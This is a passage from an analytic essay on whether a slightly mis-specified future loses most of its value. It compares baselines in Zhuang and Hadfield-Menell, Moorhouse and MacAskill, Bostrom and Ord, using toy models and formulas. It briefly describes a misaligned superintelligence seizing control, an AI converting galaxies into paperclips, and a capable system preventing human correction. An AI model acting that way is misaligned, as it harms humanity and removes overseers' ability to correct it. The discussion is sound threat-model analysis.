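Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell come closer than Yudkowsky to a claim about loss against the status quo, but they don't always use the same comparison point. The abstract refers to "arbitrarily low overall utility", which describes a level without comparing it to anything. In the introduction, people end up "arbitrarily worse off" from any initial state. They write in a caption that a single fixed proxy reliably makes the human lose utility "compared to the initial state". After the theorem, they add that even in the best case the robot eventually decreases utility, which is a loss relative to some earlier point on the route, perhaps the peak.

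Their Theorem 2 allows all of these if one fixes the starting state first and then chooses a low enough floor. The caption omits that order, so its "reliably" is correct for starting states well above the floor but wrong for some near it. Also, the loss can be unlimited only if the utility function has no lower limit.

When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn to remedies, they note the change of comparison and treat improving on the initial state and reaching the optimum as separate results. Their story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved, illustrates a loss relative to the starting point. It is also a loss beyond compensation in the strict sense, at least if compensation is measured in gold.

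### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses an explicit scale of value for the idea of a fragile future. Extinction, where humanity dies out and nothing of moral value succeeds it, is worth 0. A best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go according to a well-informed probability distribution, is worth 1. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is a eutopia.

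These numbers are defined in terms of gambles. Eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than having that other future for certain, because the gamble is worth half as much as eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this makes their view hard to accept, since it implies that one should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

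They don't use today's world as an anchor or assign it a value. They argue that, on many moral outlooks, the present is an ongoing catastrophe, for reasons that range from factory farming to abortion to the deaths of millions of children from preventable diseases, but add that none of this makes it worse than extinction. This supports their conclusion that a single flaw can remove a large part of a world's value. It also lowers b. If today's world scores very low, a future can also score low and still be an improvement.

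Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate fragility with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A future with four perfect factors and one at 0.01 has an average factor of 0.8 but a value of 0.01. With five factors, the mean value is 1/32, or about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th is 0.48. They use the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in the model, although the definition uses the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. They suggest calling a moral view "fussy" if it puts the chance of a mostly great future below about 1 per cent. About 1.5 per cent of futures are mostly great when measured against 0.48, but about 0.6 per cent are when measured against 0.64, so the choice of percentile determines whether the view in the model counts as fussy.

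The way the factors combine matters far more. The table below takes the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future throughout.

| How the five factors combine | Best feasible future | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Product, factors independent | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Product, all five factors always equal | nearly 1 | 13% |
| Average, factors independent | 0.92 | 62% |

A society that gets one thing right may well tend to get others right, so the truth could lie between the first two rows even if value is a product. The two columns in the recommender example also differed in whether they used a product or an average.

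In the model, a future can also fall far short of the best and still be a great improvement on today. Suppose that today's world has 0.3 on every factor, which makes it worth 0.0024. A future with 0.5 on every factor is worth 0.031, which is 13 times as much as today but only 5 per cent of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point without numbers when they allow that futures far below the best would be truly wonderful in absolute terms.

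On some moral views, an outcome can be far better than the status quo and still fall far short of the optimum. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a future has to use nearly all reachable resources well to be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. If an AI left our galaxy to such a society and turned the other reachable galaxies into paperclips, it would destroy almost all achievable value on this scale, but everyone alive would be far better off than today.

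People who think there is a ceiling on how good a future can be will see that case very differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy and free people at any time, no war and hardly any suffering. For illustration, they value it at 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With a third of one's credence in each view, the average is 0.53. But this average assumes that the distance between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Averaging this way implies that the discovery should have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

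The astronomers' discovery also shows that a future's share of the best feasible value can shrink because somebody has learnt something, even if nobody's life in that future changes. On an unbounded view, a future confined to the previously known region would have dropped from a high share of the best value to less than a billionth. A loss measured against the status quo can't change in this way.

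Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that ceilings offer less protection against small errors than one might expect. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is roughly proportional to its resources. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the protection depends largely on whether goods and bads count separately. Suppose they do, the common-sense utopia reaches half of the ceiling on goods, and bads count just as heavily. A civilisation that spans every reachable star but contains one solar system's worth of bads then scores at most 1 for its goods and −0.5 for its bads, which gives a total of at most 0.5. A tiny fraction of bads can therefore rule out a mostly great future, under a moral view that most people would not find extreme.

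A view that adds up goods and bads before applying the ceiling avoids this result, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it is probably easy to satisfy. They reject it because, on this view, a tiny change in the balance can move a future from as good as extinction to eutopia. One could answer that every view they consider has some strange implication, and that many readers will find this one easier to accept than indifference between having the Milky Way and having very little.

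Their claim also assumes a particular strength of optimisation. They ask how likely a mostly great future would be if people pursued the best outcomes no more seriously than they do today. If that probability is small, society would have to aim for such a future to reach it. They leave open whether society will do so, through moral agreement or through bargains between people with different values. Yudkowsky's view, by contrast, is about something that optimises hard for the wrong thing.

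### Catastrophe as lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions compare the outcome with what could have happened, not with the present, so an existential catastrophe need not make anyone worse off than they are now. If humanity settled permanently into the common-sense utopia, somebody with an unbounded view could say that it had lost 99.99 per cent of its potential.

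The words "permanent" and "drastic" partly take the place of the baseline used elsewhere. They exclude a shortfall that people can correct next year or that amounts to only a few per cent. Forethought, the research organisation that published *No Easy Eutopia*, also published *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which gives examples that meet both conditions without extinction. In one, the world never escapes a stable totalitarian regime. In another, a misaligned superintelligence takes control and keeps humans in existence, as people have done with giant pandas.

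Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, tells altruists to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule ignores differences among OK outcomes and among catastrophic ones. This would be justified if likely futures fell fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful in that case, and less useful if futures vary continuously. Forethought calls the premise of a sharp division Dichotomy and rejects it.

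The article uses a third comparison point besides the optimum and extinction, a baseline action in which one simply wastes the time or money under one's control. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the value of catastrophe close to 0. The improvement from an action x over the baseline action b is then

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

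The first product is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0 but make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. With K_b set at 1, the first product is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government makes the outcome worse by 0.04. It is still the better choice under maxipok. In this example, a permanent 5 per cent error in values, which would not count as a catastrophe, loses five times as much value as the extinction risk.

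Dichotomy and fragility are separate claims, and one argument for Dichotomy contradicts fragility. On this argument, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will come close to the optimum over time, correcting small errors in its values. Forethought objects that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep his current preferences.

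These texts switch baselines in mid-argument less often than their varied wording suggests. Only Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do so, moving between the starting state and a bare level of utility, and their theorem permits it. Carlsmith states the premise about random points that his version depends on, and Bostrom states his about two kinds of future. Moorhouse and MacAskill use one scale throughout. It is easier to switch baselines by mistake when combining the texts, for example by taking "most value" from *No Easy Eutopia* and "worse off" from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. That combination holds only if the flawed future is also worth less than what people would otherwise have had.

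### The best case for fragility

Defenders of fragility can supply that premise for one important class of errors, those that leave out people's survival or the conditions for it. Yudkowsky argues that valuable things exist because something that values them acts to create them. A system that has no use for people would still have uses for the land, energy and matter that keep them alive. If it is powerful enough to take these, almost anyone would rank the outcome below today's world. This version of the argument needs no utility scale and no estimate of the best feasible future. It fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the system pushes whatever the proxy omits down to its minimum, which here is extinction.

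Defenders of the claim also explain why such errors would survive testing. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's argument that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, because predictions fail, while nothing hits back at a goal that matches the intended one on every test and differs elsewhere. He also cites Scott Alexander's observation that moral systems agree about ordinary cases, such as that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but would lead to wildly different universes if followed to the extreme. A proxy can therefore be nearly perfect wherever anyone has looked and still be wrong by 0.25 or more somewhere else, which is enough for the bound of 2e to allow a loss of 0.5. Critics who show that a small error everywhere loses little value haven't shown that developers can achieve a small error everywhere.

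The number of things people value makes this worse. Suppose human values have 20 essential dimensions, and a proxy captures each one independently with a probability of 95 per cent. The probability that it captures all 20 is 36 per cent, and with 50 dimensions it falls to 8 per cent. If value is the product of these dimensions and a missing one counts as zero, this fairly careful process will most likely produce a worthless future. People would also get no second attempt if the system could prevent them from correcting it, as Yudkowsky expects of a sufficiently capable one.

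Both assumptions in that calculation are open to dispute. A system may get all 50 dimensions right or wrong together, because it learns about all of them from the same record of human behaviour. It may also give a dimension too little weight instead of none. In the recommender example with a product, giving well-being a tenth of the right weight still achieved 53 per cent of the optimum, and giving it a hundredth still left people better off than the old ranking did. None of these texts estimates how often a trained system omits something people value and how often it underrates it, although whether the result is "almost nothing of worth" or an ordinary shortfall depends largely on that ratio.
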